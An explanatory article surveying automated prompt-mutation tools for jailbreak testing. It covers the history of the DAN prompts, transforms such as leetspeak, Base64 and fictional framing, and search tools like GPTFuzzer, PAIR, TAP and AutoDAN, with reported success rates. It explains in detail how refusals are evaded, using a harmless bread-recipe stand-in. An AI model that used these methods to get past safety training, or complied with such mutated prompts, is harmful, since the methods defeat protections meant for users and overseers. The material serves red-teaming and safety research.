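# Automated prompt-mutation tools for jailbreak testing of language models

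## What are prompt-mutation tools, and where did they come from?

A prompt-mutation tool is a program that generates altered versions of a prompt for a language model by translating, encoding, rewording or padding it. The original prompt may be a plain request that the model refuses, or a trick that once got past the refusal but no longer works. The tool or its user then checks whether the model will answer any of the variants. Security testers use these tools for red-teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses before others do), but people without permission can use them too.

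The tools grew out of fuzzing, a software-testing method from the late 1980s, and a practice that became common on Reddit within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When a prompt stopped working, people reworded it until it worked again.

### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, which is to collect harmful queries, pair each one with a refusal, and fine-tune the model (continue its training) on the pairs. Labs also train models on people's preferences between replies and on feedback from other AI models, as *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) mentions.

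A model learns wording this way, among other things. Xue and colleagues call the cues that set off a refusal "refusal triggers", and these include harmless phrases that happened to appear in the harmful training examples. Suppose a developer trained a model to refuse requests for bread recipes, using a few thousand questions that began "How do I make". The model might well refuse a question about making a paper hat. It might also give the recipe to someone who asked in words that the training examples never used. Xue and colleagues studied the first kind of error, called overrefusal, whereas prompt-mutation tools search for prompts that cause the second.

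Newer training methods go beyond the basic method but do not close the gap. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three of them on three open models of eight or nine billion parameters: fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimization, which teaches from better and worse replies. The methods changed how the models computed a refusal internally. But none spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also preserving general ability and keeping the behaviour easy to correct with small edits. The researchers caution against relying on any of the three where security is critical.

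OpenAI changed the goal of its safety training with GPT-5. *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training the model to give a safe answer instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI's example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display, which could come from someone planning a party or someone building a bomb. A model trained this way may answer in part, so it is harder to judge whether it refused than it was in 2023.

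### Jailbreaks and templates

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The word comes from iPhone owners who "jailbroke" their devices to install apps they chose themselves (Metz, 2023, *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*).

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak more exactly. The attacker wants an answer to a prompt P, which asks for something the model is trained to refuse, and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic response to P and fails if the model refuses. Any other response is labelled "unclear". For the model trained to refuse questions about bread, P might be "How do I bake a loaf?" and P′ the same question in Morse code. A reply that misreads the code and talks about boats would be unclear. The attacker has only black-box access,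 meaning they see only the model's inputs and outputs, but they can choose each new P′ based on earlier replies. The response doesn't have to be accurate, so a recipe that leaves out the yeast still counts as a successful jailbreak.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to divert the model from its user's task. It differs from jailbreaking, although some papers from 2023 conflate the two.

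Many of the jailbreaks that people share have two parts, which *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the template and the question. The template is the reusable part, usually a scene or a role, with a slot for the question. For example, a template might describe a village bakery where an old baker answers an apprentice, and end in a blank. Both "How do I bake a loaf?" and "How do I keep a starter alive?" fit the blank without any change to the scene. A template that works once may therefore work for hundreds of requests, and test sets grow quickly because each template can be combined with every question. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest early survey of jailbreaks in circulation, put 390 forbidden questions into 55 jailbreak prompts and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests.

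The split also lets a tool either vary the bakery scenario while keeping the request the same, or drop the scenario and vary the request itself.

### Fuzzing, from programs to language models

*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) traces fuzzing to a stormy night when one of the three researchers had logged on to his workstation from home over a dial-up line. The rain was putting stray characters on the line, and they were crashing ordinary programs. Barton Miller included the idea in a list of projects for his graduate class in the fall of 1988, according to UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, and the study appeared in a journal in December 1990. The team used a tool called fuzz to feed streams of random characters to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On most versions, between a quarter and a third of the programs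 crashed or hung. The test counted only crashes and hangs as failures, so a program could pass even if its output was senseless.

A program that opens image files will reject most random input at the first few bytes, so random input rarely tests the code behind that check. Zalewski's *american fuzzy lop* (AFL), a fuzzer from 2013, addresses this by using feedback from the program to choose which files to mutate. The user loads a few valid files into a queue. AFL takes the next file, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's measured behaviour unchanged, and mutates it repeatedly. If a mutant causes a transition between internal states that AFL has not recorded before, AFL adds it to the queue to be mutated in turn, even if it didn't crash the program.

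The steps carry over to language models with new contents:

| Step | Fuzzing a program | Fuzzing a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a seed | A small valid file, such as an image | A request, or a hand-written template |
| Mutate it | Flip bytes and make similar low-level changes | Reword, extend, shorten or combine text |
| Run it | Open the file in the program | Send the prompt to the model |
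| Evaluate | Look for a crash, a hang or a new internal state | Decide whether the reply answers the request |
| Keep what proves interesting | Return the mutant to the queue | Return the successful variant to the pool |

The comparison with software fuzzing is imperfect in places. Random changes to the bytes of an English paragraph mostly produce rubbish, but models cope well with misspelt English, and Shen and colleagues got good results with simple random typos, as the figures further on show. *LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states flatly that mutation from software testing cannot be applied to language models, which seems too strong given those results. The loss of AFL's feedback is more serious. An outside tester sees a model's reply but none of its internal states, so there is no direct equivalent of a mutant that crashed nothing but reached new code.

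Evaluation is the part of software testing that carries over least well to language models. A crash is easy to recognize, but a person or a program has to read a model's reply and decide whether it gives harmful instructions. That judgment can go badly wrong. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) sent mutated requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model seemed to refuse the original request and comply with the variant. The researchers then checked by hand that the variant still carried the harmful intent and that the reply really complied, and 19 cases passed both checks.

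### Two kinds of tool

Any prompt-mutation test has four parts. The seed is the prompt or template that the variants are made from. A transform is a single operation that alters the seed. The target is the model under test, and the judge, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether a reply counts as a successful jailbreak. Tools differ in how many of these parts they contain.

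A transform suite contains only the transforms. The user types in a seed, picks some operations and gets text back. One of the simplest operations is ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet and turns "bread recipe" into "oernq erpvcr". Others swap letters for similar-looking digits or translate the whole request into another language. The user may then paste the result into an ordinary chat window. In that case the user also judges the response, and the suite receives no information about the outcome.

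An automatic mutator runs the whole loop, given seeds, a connection to the target and a query budget (the number of prompts the tester may send). It makes a variant, sends it to the target, has the judge rule on the reply, and uses the ruling to choose the next variant. In PAIR, one of the search tools that Moshood and colleagues cite, the mutator is itself a language model that reads the target's replies and revises its prompt.

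Their own program, LEST, falls between the two. It sends its prompts to the target automatically, but like a transform suite, it applies fixed operations and doesn't use the replies to write new variants. It applied seven operations to 97 seed requests, and both models received the same 1,836 variants, which makes the results comparable. A mutator that adapts to each target loses this comparability, but it can use the results of earlier variants to write later ones. If the judge wrongly passes a reply, though, the mutator puts a useless variant back into the pool and builds on it.

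### Early history, to the end of 2023

People did all this by hand before anyone automated it. In December 2022 a college student who gave his name as Walker posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character exempt from the usual rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) reports that within days some users found that the prompt no longer worked and suspected OpenAI of closing the loophole, while others changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Vice dates DAN 5.0 to 4 February 2023 and two further versions to 7 February. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, where, Metz reports, visitors could post prompts and vote on how well they worked.

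Reddit users were thus already running a kind of fuzzer, with DAN as the seed, their edits as the transforms and their votes as the judge. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had appeared online between December 2022 and December 2023, and grouped them by textual similarity into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families lasted an average of 208 days. The researchers suggest that effectiveness may explain the difference, since people keep sharing and varying prompts that work. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days.

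Rewording jailbreak prompts seems to have made them more effective. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, tested 78 prompts from Albert's site, nearly all of which relied on pretence. DAN 5.0 succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and DAN 9.0 in all 200. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI having learned to block the older versions. That is a reasonable guess, but the comparison covers only four versions of one prompt, and the later ones may have been better written.

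Better evidence comes from testing the same prompts on successive versions of the same model. Shen and colleagues tested three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT of the time, and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack succeeds. For prompts from the larger families, the average ASR was 0.685 on the March 2023 version, 0.671 on the June version and 0.103 on the November version. The November version even refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside one of the old templates, which suggests that OpenAI had trained the model, or a filter around it, to recognise the templates themselves.

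If so, a template that looked different should get through, and many did. The best of the old prompts had fallen to an ASR of 0.477 on the November version. Adding random typos to 5% of its words raised that to 0.778, and typos in 10% raised it to 0.857. Translating it into Chinese and back by machine gave 0.600. The average ASR across the prompts was lower, between 0.269 and 0.388 depending on the method, and by that measure 5% typos did better than 10%. Still, every method at least doubled the starting average of 0.103, and it typically took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original prompt's score.

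Yu and colleagues open the GPTFUZZER paper with a single case of the same kind. A template that worked on the March version of GPT-3.5 failed on the June version, but it worked on both after they added new text at the beginning and left the rest unchanged. One example is weak support for a general claim, and going by the averages above, the June update had blocked few templates in the first place. The November results cover dozens of prompts and are much stronger evidence that training a model against known templates can leave it open to close variants of them. Writing those variants by hand was slow, and each new model would require more. Yu and colleagues therefore had a program do the rewording, with templates that people had already written as its first seeds.

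## How does a transform suite turn one prompt into thousands?

A transform suite produces many prompts from a short list of operations by applying several in a row. With 12 operations, a user gets 12 variants of a request from single operations, 132 from sequences of two different operations, and 1,320 from sequences of three. Many of these variants are useless because some operations undo or garble others.

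### Five families of transforms

Determinism and reversibility are the properties that matter most for chaining. A deterministic transform always gives the same output for the same input, and a reversible one keeps enough information for a program to restore the original request.

| Family | What "bread recipe" might become | Deterministic? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | br34d r3c1p3 | Yes for fixed swaps, no for random typos | Mostly for swaps, no for deletions |
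| Encodings and ciphers | YnJlYWQgcmVjaXBl | Yes | Yes |
| Translation | recette de pain | Not when a model translates | Roughly, by translating back |
| Rewording by a model | how to make a loaf | No | No, though a reader still sees the meaning |
| Framing | A story in which a baker teaches an apprentice the recipe | Yes with a fixed template | Yes, if the template leaves the request intact |

Character changes alter the spelling and keep the words in place. The best known is leetspeak, which *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) applies to six letters: a becomes 4, e becomes 3, i becomes 1, o becomes 0, s becomes 5 and t becomes 7. A program can reverse this unless the request already contained digits, in which case "bake 4 loaves" comes back as "bake a loaves". The paper also tests swapping Latin letters for identical-looking Cyrillic ones and, separately, putting an invisible zero-width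 space between every two characters. Both changes leave the text looking normal on a screen but alter the string a computer processes. Deleting all the vowels is just as mechanical but loses information, since "brd" could be bread, beard, board or bird.

A tool can reproduce the same random typos only if it fixes the random seed, the number that determines its random choices. This seed is unrelated to a seed prompt. The AI security company Dreadnode offers a typo transform with settings for the error rate and the random seed, and gives the example of "hello" becoming "heklo".

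Encodings and ciphers rewrite the whole text by a rule that a program can reverse. A Caesar cipher that shifts each letter three places turns "bread recipe" into "euhdg uhflsh". Base64, a standard way of writing computer data with 64 printable characters, gives the string in the table. LangWatch, which makes a testing library, points out that such encodings cost nothing to produce because they need no calls to a language model. Its library puts a short preamble before the encoded message to explain how to decode it.

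These transforms often fail when used alone. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), Base64, ROT13 and vowel removal averaged an ASR of 1.3% on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and ROT13 never succeeded. Models this small may be unable to read ROT13, so its failure doesn't show that their safety training covered it.

Translation usually relies on a second language model, which may refuse the request. *Same Attack, Different Judge* translated 100 harmful requests into Chinese, retrying refusals with a stricter prompt and with other models until all 100 were done. Translation also can't be reversed exactly. "Recette de pain" may come back as "bread recipe" or "recipe for bread". A person would accept either, but a program that compares strings would treat them as different.

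Rewording goes further, because a language model chooses new words in the same language. *NINJA*, an open-source tool, sends the user's prompt to a language model with instructions to rewrite it and never act on it. The model picks five techniques from a catalogue of 12, such as swapping synonyms, changing the tone or making the description more abstract, and returns five labelled variants. NINJA never contacts the system under test, so the user pastes the variants into it. According to the tool's documentation, rewriting models of 7 to 13 billion parameters produce flat, predictable rewrites, and serious work needs about 70 billion. Rewording can also lose the point of the request, so Moshood and colleagues checked by hand that their variants kept it.

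Framing keeps the request the same and changes the situation around it, as the bakery template does. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, make the same distinction in their six-class catalogue of prompt-injection techniques. They count a technique as obfuscation when the instruction keeps its meaning but is no longer written in plain form. That covers the first four families in the table, while personas, fiction and games belong to a separate class.

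Limited evidence suggests that framing works better than obfuscation. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), 48 master's students attacked a small Italian-English model by hand. Conversations that used roles or fictional scenes succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 9.4% for encoding and obfuscation and 6.4% for plain requests. But most conversations mixed several techniques, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one family of techniques.

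### Counting the chains

If a suite has n transforms and uses each at most once in a chain, there are n choices for the first step, n − 1 for the second and n − 2 for the third. This gives n(n − 1) two-step chains and n(n − 1)(n − 2) three-step chains.

| Transforms in the suite | Two-step chains | Three-step chains |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 132 | 1,320 |
| 20 | 380 | 6,840 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 970,200 |
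| 200 | 39,800 | 7,880,400 |

Applying 132 chains to each of 520 requests produces 68,640 prompts. Adjustable settings multiply that total. A Caesar cipher, for example, can shift the alphabet by 1 to 25 places. A tool can also pick a separate transform for each word, so 12 transforms allow 12⁵, or 248,832, combinations for the five-word request "Give me a bread recipe".

There are fewer different prompts than chains, because some chains produce identical text. Reversing "bread recipe" and then applying leetspeak gives "3p1c3r d43rb", and so does applying leetspeak first. Other chains have the same effect as a single transform. Putting the words in reverse order and then reversing the letters within each word gives the same text as reversing the whole string.

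Other chains break, as when a step after Base64 changes the capitalization and ruins the message, because Base64 treats capital and small letters as different symbols. *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) dealt with this by restricting the order of transforms. Binary and Base64 had to come after any transform that works on whole words, and a change of format, such as wrapping the text in the markup language LaTeX, had to come last. Even with these rules, the paper's library of 20 transforms allowed thousands of chains of two or three steps.

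Huang also required every transform f to have an inverse f⁻¹ that restores the text, so that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s for any text s, apart from slight differences such as capitalization. A chain of invertible transforms can also be inverted by undoing the steps in reverse order, so the inverse of g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))) is f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(s))). Invertibility matters most for the target's reply, because a tester can ask the target to answer in the same code and a program can then decode thousands of replies without human help.

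The target also has to understand the code, so Huang's program used a harmless sentence containing every letter of the alphabet to write step-by-step instructions for each chain, and added them to the prompt.

Chaining transforms gave the tester far more variants to try, but each variant was apparently no more likely to succeed. Huang compared two attacks on a set of 320 harmful requests. One tried each of the 20 transforms on its own, and the other tried 25 random chains. Both counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded, and their success rates were similar. Huang concludes that a random chain may be about as effective, on average, as a single transform.

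People who write attacks also seem to combine only a few techniques at a time. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 prompt-injection templates from 13 public benchmarks. The median template combined three techniques from two of their six classes, and no template used all six classes.

### h4rm3l: an attack written as a program

Order and settings are easier to control in a programming language than in a menu of buttons. Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *h4rm3l*, designed a small language for this purpose. An attack in h4rm3l is a short program, written in Python, that takes a request and returns an altered version. It has the form

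D₁(θ₁).then(D₂(θ₂)).then(D₃(θ₃))

where each D is a transform and each θ stands for that transform's settings. The researchers call the transforms primitives.

An example program on the *h4rm3l* website inserts strings of hexadecimal digits between words, then deletes each character with a probability of 0.1. Both steps use a fixed random seed, so anyone who runs the program on the same request gets the same result. Changing 0.1 to 0.2 produces a different attack without any new code. Like a template, the program works on any request.

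Some more elaborate primitives call another language model to translate or rephrase the request. Two others are general. One adds any chosen text before or after the request, which covers most framing, and the other runs any Python function on it. Together these two can express every alteration of a text, but Doumbouya and colleagues found that the specialised primitives still helped. They used a language model to write new h4rm3l programs modelled on earlier ones that had scored well. With the full set of primitives, the 20 best programs against one target passed an average ASR of 80% by the tenth round. With only the two general primitives, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds.

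In the same experiments, programs with more primitives generally had higher success rates, apparently the opposite of Huang's result. However, these programs were not random chains. A model wrote them by imitating programs that had already worked, so it could choose steps that fit together, and the longer programs may also have come later in the search. The scores were also rough, because each program was tested on only five requests during the search and the automatic judge agreed with human labels 78% of the time.

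### Parseltongue, G0DM0D3 and Dreadnode

Two tools share the name Parseltongue. One is a browser extension. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, it converts text into formats such as binary, Base64 and leetspeak, and shows how the text is split into tokens, the short pieces that a model processes. The other is a module of G0DM0D3, an open-source framework for testing language models.

According to *G0DM0D3*, an analysis by the AI safety research project Failure First, the module alters only the words in a prompt that appear on its list of 54 likely to trigger a refusal. It has six ways of altering their characters, including leetspeak, look-alike letters and invisible characters. If "bread" were on the list, "Give me a bread recipe" would become "Give me a br34d recipe". This avoids a weakness of full encodings, which require the target to decode the whole message.

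Parseltongue is one of five modules in G0DM0D3, a framework that does much more than transform prompts. The other modules adjust how random a model's output is, strip hedges and disclaimers from replies, send a prompt to as many as 51 models at once and score the replies, and supply ready-made jailbreaks. There is little evidence of how well the framework works. Failure First notes that its makers tested the modules separately and reported no overall success rate. Parseltongue's score of 100% means only that it found all 54 words on its own list. The score doesn't measure whether a model answers the altered prompt.

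Dreadnode's suite is much larger. *Transforms* puts the total at more than 600, but a user can't chain all of them on one piece of text. More than 160 work on images, audio or video, according to *Multimodal transforms*, and others target software agents or a model's training data. Even so, 44 text transforms would be enough for 79,464 three-step chains. The translation transform has no fixed number of variants because the user supplies the language.

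Dreadnode's users can apply the transforms one after another or attach them to an automatic search. In the search, another program writes the prompts, and the transforms alter them before they reach the target. PyRIT, Microsoft's testing toolkit, works similarly, using transforms called "converters."

### What happened when researchers tried every pair

Huang sampled chains at random, and Doumbouya and colleagues searched for good ones. Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Jailbreaking*, instead tested every ordered pair from a set of 12 transforms, which they call mutators. The set covers most of the families above and includes translation, added symbols, encryption, paraphrase, fictional scenes, assigned roles, and attempts to mislead the model about what is ethical or to claim special privileges. Every mutator, even encryption, calls a language model, so none is deterministic.

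The researchers applied the 132 pairs to 520 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek's chat model. They first tested each mutator alone. The average ASR was between 7.0% and 14.8%, depending on the target model. Most mutators scored below that average, but fictional scenes reached 46.6% to 69.9%.

A pair then had to pass two tests, completeness and validity. A prompt is complete if both changes survive in its final version. If a tool puts the bread request into a story and then translates it, the result should be a story in another language. The researchers used a separate classifier to look for traces of each mutator, and for each target they dropped the pairs that produced fewer complete prompts than the median. A pair is valid if its ASR, counted over the complete prompts only, is higher than the ASR of either mutator alone.

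Between 5% and 14% of the 132 pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the model. No pair improved the success rate on all three models.

Many failures came from the order of the steps. When the mutator that adds symbols went first, most pairs produced no complete prompts. The second mutator is a language model that has to read and rewrite the first one's output, which is hard when the text is damaged. Suppose the first step turns "bread recipe" into "euhdg uhflsh" and the second has to paraphrase it. The model either finds no synonyms for "euhdg" or decodes the text and paraphrases the plain words, which removes the cipher, so only one change remains. Mutators that change the argument but not the spelling did much better. Those that made misleading claims about ethics kept both changes in about 420 of the 520 prompts on average.

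This problem arises partly from using models for every step. Ordinary code can apply Base64 to any text without understanding it, so a chain like Huang's keeps every change as long as the order is valid. The difficulty is then for the target, which has to undo all the steps before it can answer.

Some pairs kept both changes without making the attack more successful. When prompt injection (here, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions) was combined with added symbols, translation, encryption or paraphrase, an average of 338 prompts per pair were complete, but the ASR was 0.76%. Adding a fictional scene as the second step raised the success rate of many weak mutators, but the pair still did worse than the fictional scene alone, so the first step was making the scene less effective.

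The 5–14% figure is less exact than it looks. The median cut-off removed about half the pairs regardless of how often they succeeded, so the share was about twice as high among the remaining pairs. The classifiers that checked completeness were right about 92% of the time, and each prompt needed two such checks. To test validity, the researchers scored each pair only on its complete prompts but scored the single mutators on all 520, so the groups they compared were unequal. Any gain counted, however small, so if both mutators had an ASR of zero on their own, a single success was enough for the pair to pass.

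The choice of models also limits the finding. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo were already old in 2026, and Bugnot and colleagues picked them because stronger guardrails might have blocked the weaker mutators altogether. Chains of three or more steps remain untested, as do newer models, which may decode a layered prompt more reliably but also refuse it more often.

The researchers also chained each pair in a fixed order and never used the target's replies to choose the next one. Choosing components by their results can give a very different outcome. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes an attack that combines the best-performing components of two existing multi-turn attacks. It had a higher success rate than either of them on 19 of 21 models.

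## How does an automatic mutator find the variants that work?

An automatic mutator keeps the variants that work and makes more like them. Every test requires a query to the target, so the mutator can try only a small fraction of the variants that a long list of transforms could produce. Much of its design therefore concerns choosing which prompt to alter next. Most later fuzzers follow the design of GPTFuzzer, a 2023 program in which Yu and colleagues adapted AFL to language models.

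### GPTFuzzer's loop

GPTFuzzer starts with a pool of 77 human-written templates from the collection that Liu and colleagues had tested on ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues chose templates whose slot could take any question. They also turned conversations of several turns into single prompts, so that each attempt would cost one query. The program then repeats five steps:

1. It picks a template from the pool as the seed.
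2. It has a language model rewrite the template. In the 2023 experiments this was ChatGPT.
3. It puts the question into the new template's slot and sends the result to the target.
4. A judge, here a small classifier that was right about 96% of the time, decides whether the reply answers the question.
5. If the attempt succeeded, the new template joins the pool. If it failed, the program discards it.

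The loop ends when the query budget runs out or the program has found what it was looking for.

Suppose the target refuses questions about bread and the pool contains the bakery template. The rewriting model moves the scene to a ship's galley, where a cook teaches a cabin boy. If the target now gives the recipe, the galley template joins the pool, and a later round may mutate it again. If the target refuses, GPTFuzzer discards the galley template, even if it came close. Unlike AFL, which keeps some files that don't cause a crash, GPTFuzzer records only whether the judge passed the reply.

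The program can test each new template on one question or on many. With one question, each template takes one query and the reward is 1 or 0. To find a template that works widely, Yu and colleagues tried each new one on 100 questions and used the share of successes as the reward. This reward is more fine-grained, but each template takes 100 queries, so a limit of 50,000 queries allows only 500 new templates.

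### Five ways to rewrite a template

GPTFuzzer has five operators, each of which is an instruction to the rewriting model.

| Operator | Instruction | What the bakery template might become |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Write a new template in the same style with different content | A ship's cook teaches a cabin boy |
| Crossover | Merge two templates | The old baker answers the apprentice on a radio quiz |
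| Expand | Add text at the beginning | A description of the village, then the bakery scene |
| Shorten | Condense the template and keep its meaning | The same scene in one sentence |
| Rephrase | Reword each sentence and keep its meaning | An elderly baker replies to a trainee |

Expand adds text only at the beginning because the rewriting model often failed to follow instructions to insert it elsewhere. The model samples its words at random, so the same operator can turn one seed into many different templates.

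Yu and colleagues tested each operator alone against Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta with unusually thorough refusal training. The best template the program found worked on 47% of the 100 questions with crossover alone, 23% with shorten alone, and 60% with all five operators. For the 2024 version of the program, called LLM-Fuzzer, they removed one operator at a time. The best template worked on 51% to 56% of a new set of questions, compared with 58% for the full program. Dropping shorten or rephrase lowered the result by between two and three points, which could be chance, because the full program's result had a standard deviation of three points across five runs.

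None of the five operators changes the question, so a keyword filter can still find "bread recipe" inside the galley scene, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the new templates tended to reuse phrases and structures from the old ones, so the program was better at reviving known jailbreaks than at inventing new ones.

### Choosing the next seed

The simplest ways to choose a seed are to pick one at random or to take each in turn. Both spend as many queries on templates that almost never work as on good ones. An alternative is to score every seed and pick the highest:

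score = r̄ + c√(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the seed's average reward so far, N is the number of rounds the program has run, n is the number of times it has picked this seed, and c is a constant. The first term favours seeds that have done well, while the second favours seeds that the program has rarely tried and shrinks as n grows. The rule is called UCB (upper confidence bound).

Take N = 100 and c = 0.5. Seed A has an average reward of 0.6 over 40 tries, and seed B has an average of 0.3 over only four:

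A: 0.6 + 0.5 × √(9.21 / 41) ≈ 0.84

B: 0.3 + 0.5 × √(9.21 / 5) ≈ 0.98

The program picks B. Four tries give little evidence of how good a seed is, and B might turn out to be better than A. If B's average stays at 0.3, the program picks it four times before A's score overtakes B's. With c = 0.1, the program would have picked A immediately, because A would have scored 0.65 and B 0.44.

This rule can get stuck on one family of templates. Suppose the bakery template succeeds early. Its high average makes the program pick it more often, and each success adds a close variant to the pool. A variant that the program has never picked has n = 0, so its second term alone is 1.52 in the example above, and the program picks it next. Soon most of the queries use templates about village bakers and ships' cooks, while an unrelated template that failed on its first try has yet to get a second.

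MCTS-Explore, the method Yu and colleagues settled on, arranges the templates as a family tree to counter this. (MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs.) The original seeds sit just below the root, and each successful variant hangs below the template it came from. To choose a seed, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest UCB score until it reaches a template with no children.

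Ordinary tree search would always go to the bottom of the tree, so a good template could never serve as a seed again once it had a successful variant. MCTS-Explore therefore has a chance of stopping at each step on the way down, which Yu and colleagues set at 10%. It also reduces the reward for a success by 0.1 for every template on the path, to a minimum of 0.2. A full success counts as 0.7 at the end of a path of three templates and 0.2 at the end of a path of eight or more. Every template on the path is credited with the reduced reward, so the search visits deep families less often.

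Against Llama-2, the best template found with random selection worked on 34% of the questions, compared with 50% for ordinary tree search, 54% for UCB and 58% for MCTS-Explore. Most of the gain therefore came from using past results to choose templates, rather than from the specific method. MCTS-Explore beat UCB by four points, which is only slightly more than the variation between runs.

### Results on the questions that Llama-2 resisted

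Before fuzzing, Yu and colleagues tested 100 questions in all 77 templates. At least one template worked for every question on ChatGPT and on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, no template worked for 46 of the questions, and 47 of the 77 templates never worked. They then ran GPTFuzzer on each of those 46 questions with a limit of 500 queries, using four different sets of starting templates.

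| Starting templates | Questions answered | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 of 46 | 178 |
| Those that had worked on at least one question | 45 of 46 | 106 |
| The five best | 46 of 46 | 22 |
| Those that had never worked | 21 of 46 | 359 |

The figure of 22 queries per question excludes the queries used to find the five best templates. Finding them took 7,700 queries to Llama-2, or about 167 for each of the 46 questions, which brings the total to roughly 190 per question. Starting with all 77 templates took slightly fewer. Starting with the five best saves queries only for someone who already has the test results or wants to attack many more questions.

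The last row is more surprising, because templates that had failed on all 100 questions still led to variants that worked on 21 of the hardest. Yu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the model against those exact texts, but that the underlying tricks still worked. However, the search stopped at the first reply that the judge passed, so one wrong verdict was enough to count as a success.

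The 2024 experiment was stricter. Yu and colleagues collected 100 questions that none of the 77 templates could get past either Llama-2 or a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and repeated the test five times. With up to 500 queries per question, the program succeeded on an average of 97 questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama-2. It needed about 225 queries on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama-2, at a cost of five or six US cents per question. Both models have long since been replaced by their makers.

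The 2023 paper also compared GPTFuzzer with rewriting that used no feedback. The researchers had ChatGPT reword the best human template five times, and the rewordings worked about as well as the human templates. GPTFuzzer's evolved templates did much better on every model, but they came from a search of 80,000 queries, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of feedback from that of many more attempts.

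### Getting more out of each reply

A refusal often contains a reason. If the target replies that it doesn't teach baking to amateurs, a person would try again as a student at a culinary school, but GPTFuzzer would record a zero. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, which uses the text of the reply and needs no library of templates. An attacker model writes a prompt, and the target answers it. If the judge scores the attempt as a failure, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, writes an assessment of what to improve, and tries again. The attacker model has access to the whole history, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

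Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations per request, each with at most three attempts, for a maximum of 90 queries. They started the conversations with three instructions, which told the attacker model to rely on logical argument, endorsement by an authority or role play. PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests with Vicuna-13B, 73% with Gemini Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5 and 48% with GPT-4, but only 4% with Llama-2 and at most 3% with two early Claude models. Three attempts allow only two revisions, and the researchers found that many short conversations generally worked better than a few long ones. PAIR's success therefore seems to depend at least as much on starting over as on learning from refusals.

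The paper reports an average of 23.7 queries per success on GPT-4, but this covers only the requests that succeeded. The other 52 requests failed after using all 90 queries they were allowed. Including those queries raises the average to about 121 per success. This matters when comparing tools, because some papers divide all queries by the number of successes and others do not.

TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends PAIR. In each round, the attacker model writes several revisions of every prompt it has kept, and a second model, the evaluator, removes those that no longer match the original request. The program then sends only the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores the replies and keeps the best few prompts for the next round. With two revisions per prompt and a limit of four kept prompts, a round uses at most eight target queries. *Tree of Attacks* (2023)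 describes PAIR as the special case with one revision per prompt and no pruning. In its experiments, branching raised the success rate and pruning reduced the number of queries.

AutoDAN, also from 2023, ranks prompts even when the target refuses all of them. It is a genetic algorithm: it keeps a population of prompts, scores them, and builds the next generation from the sentences and wording of the high scorers. The score is the probability that the target assigns to a reply that opens by agreeing. If one bakery prompt raises that probability from almost nothing to 2%, the target will still refuse nearly every time, but AutoDAN can build on the improvement. This score is much closer to AFL's feedback than a verdict of success or failure is. However, the attacker needs the model's internal probabilities, which commercial services rarely reveal in full.

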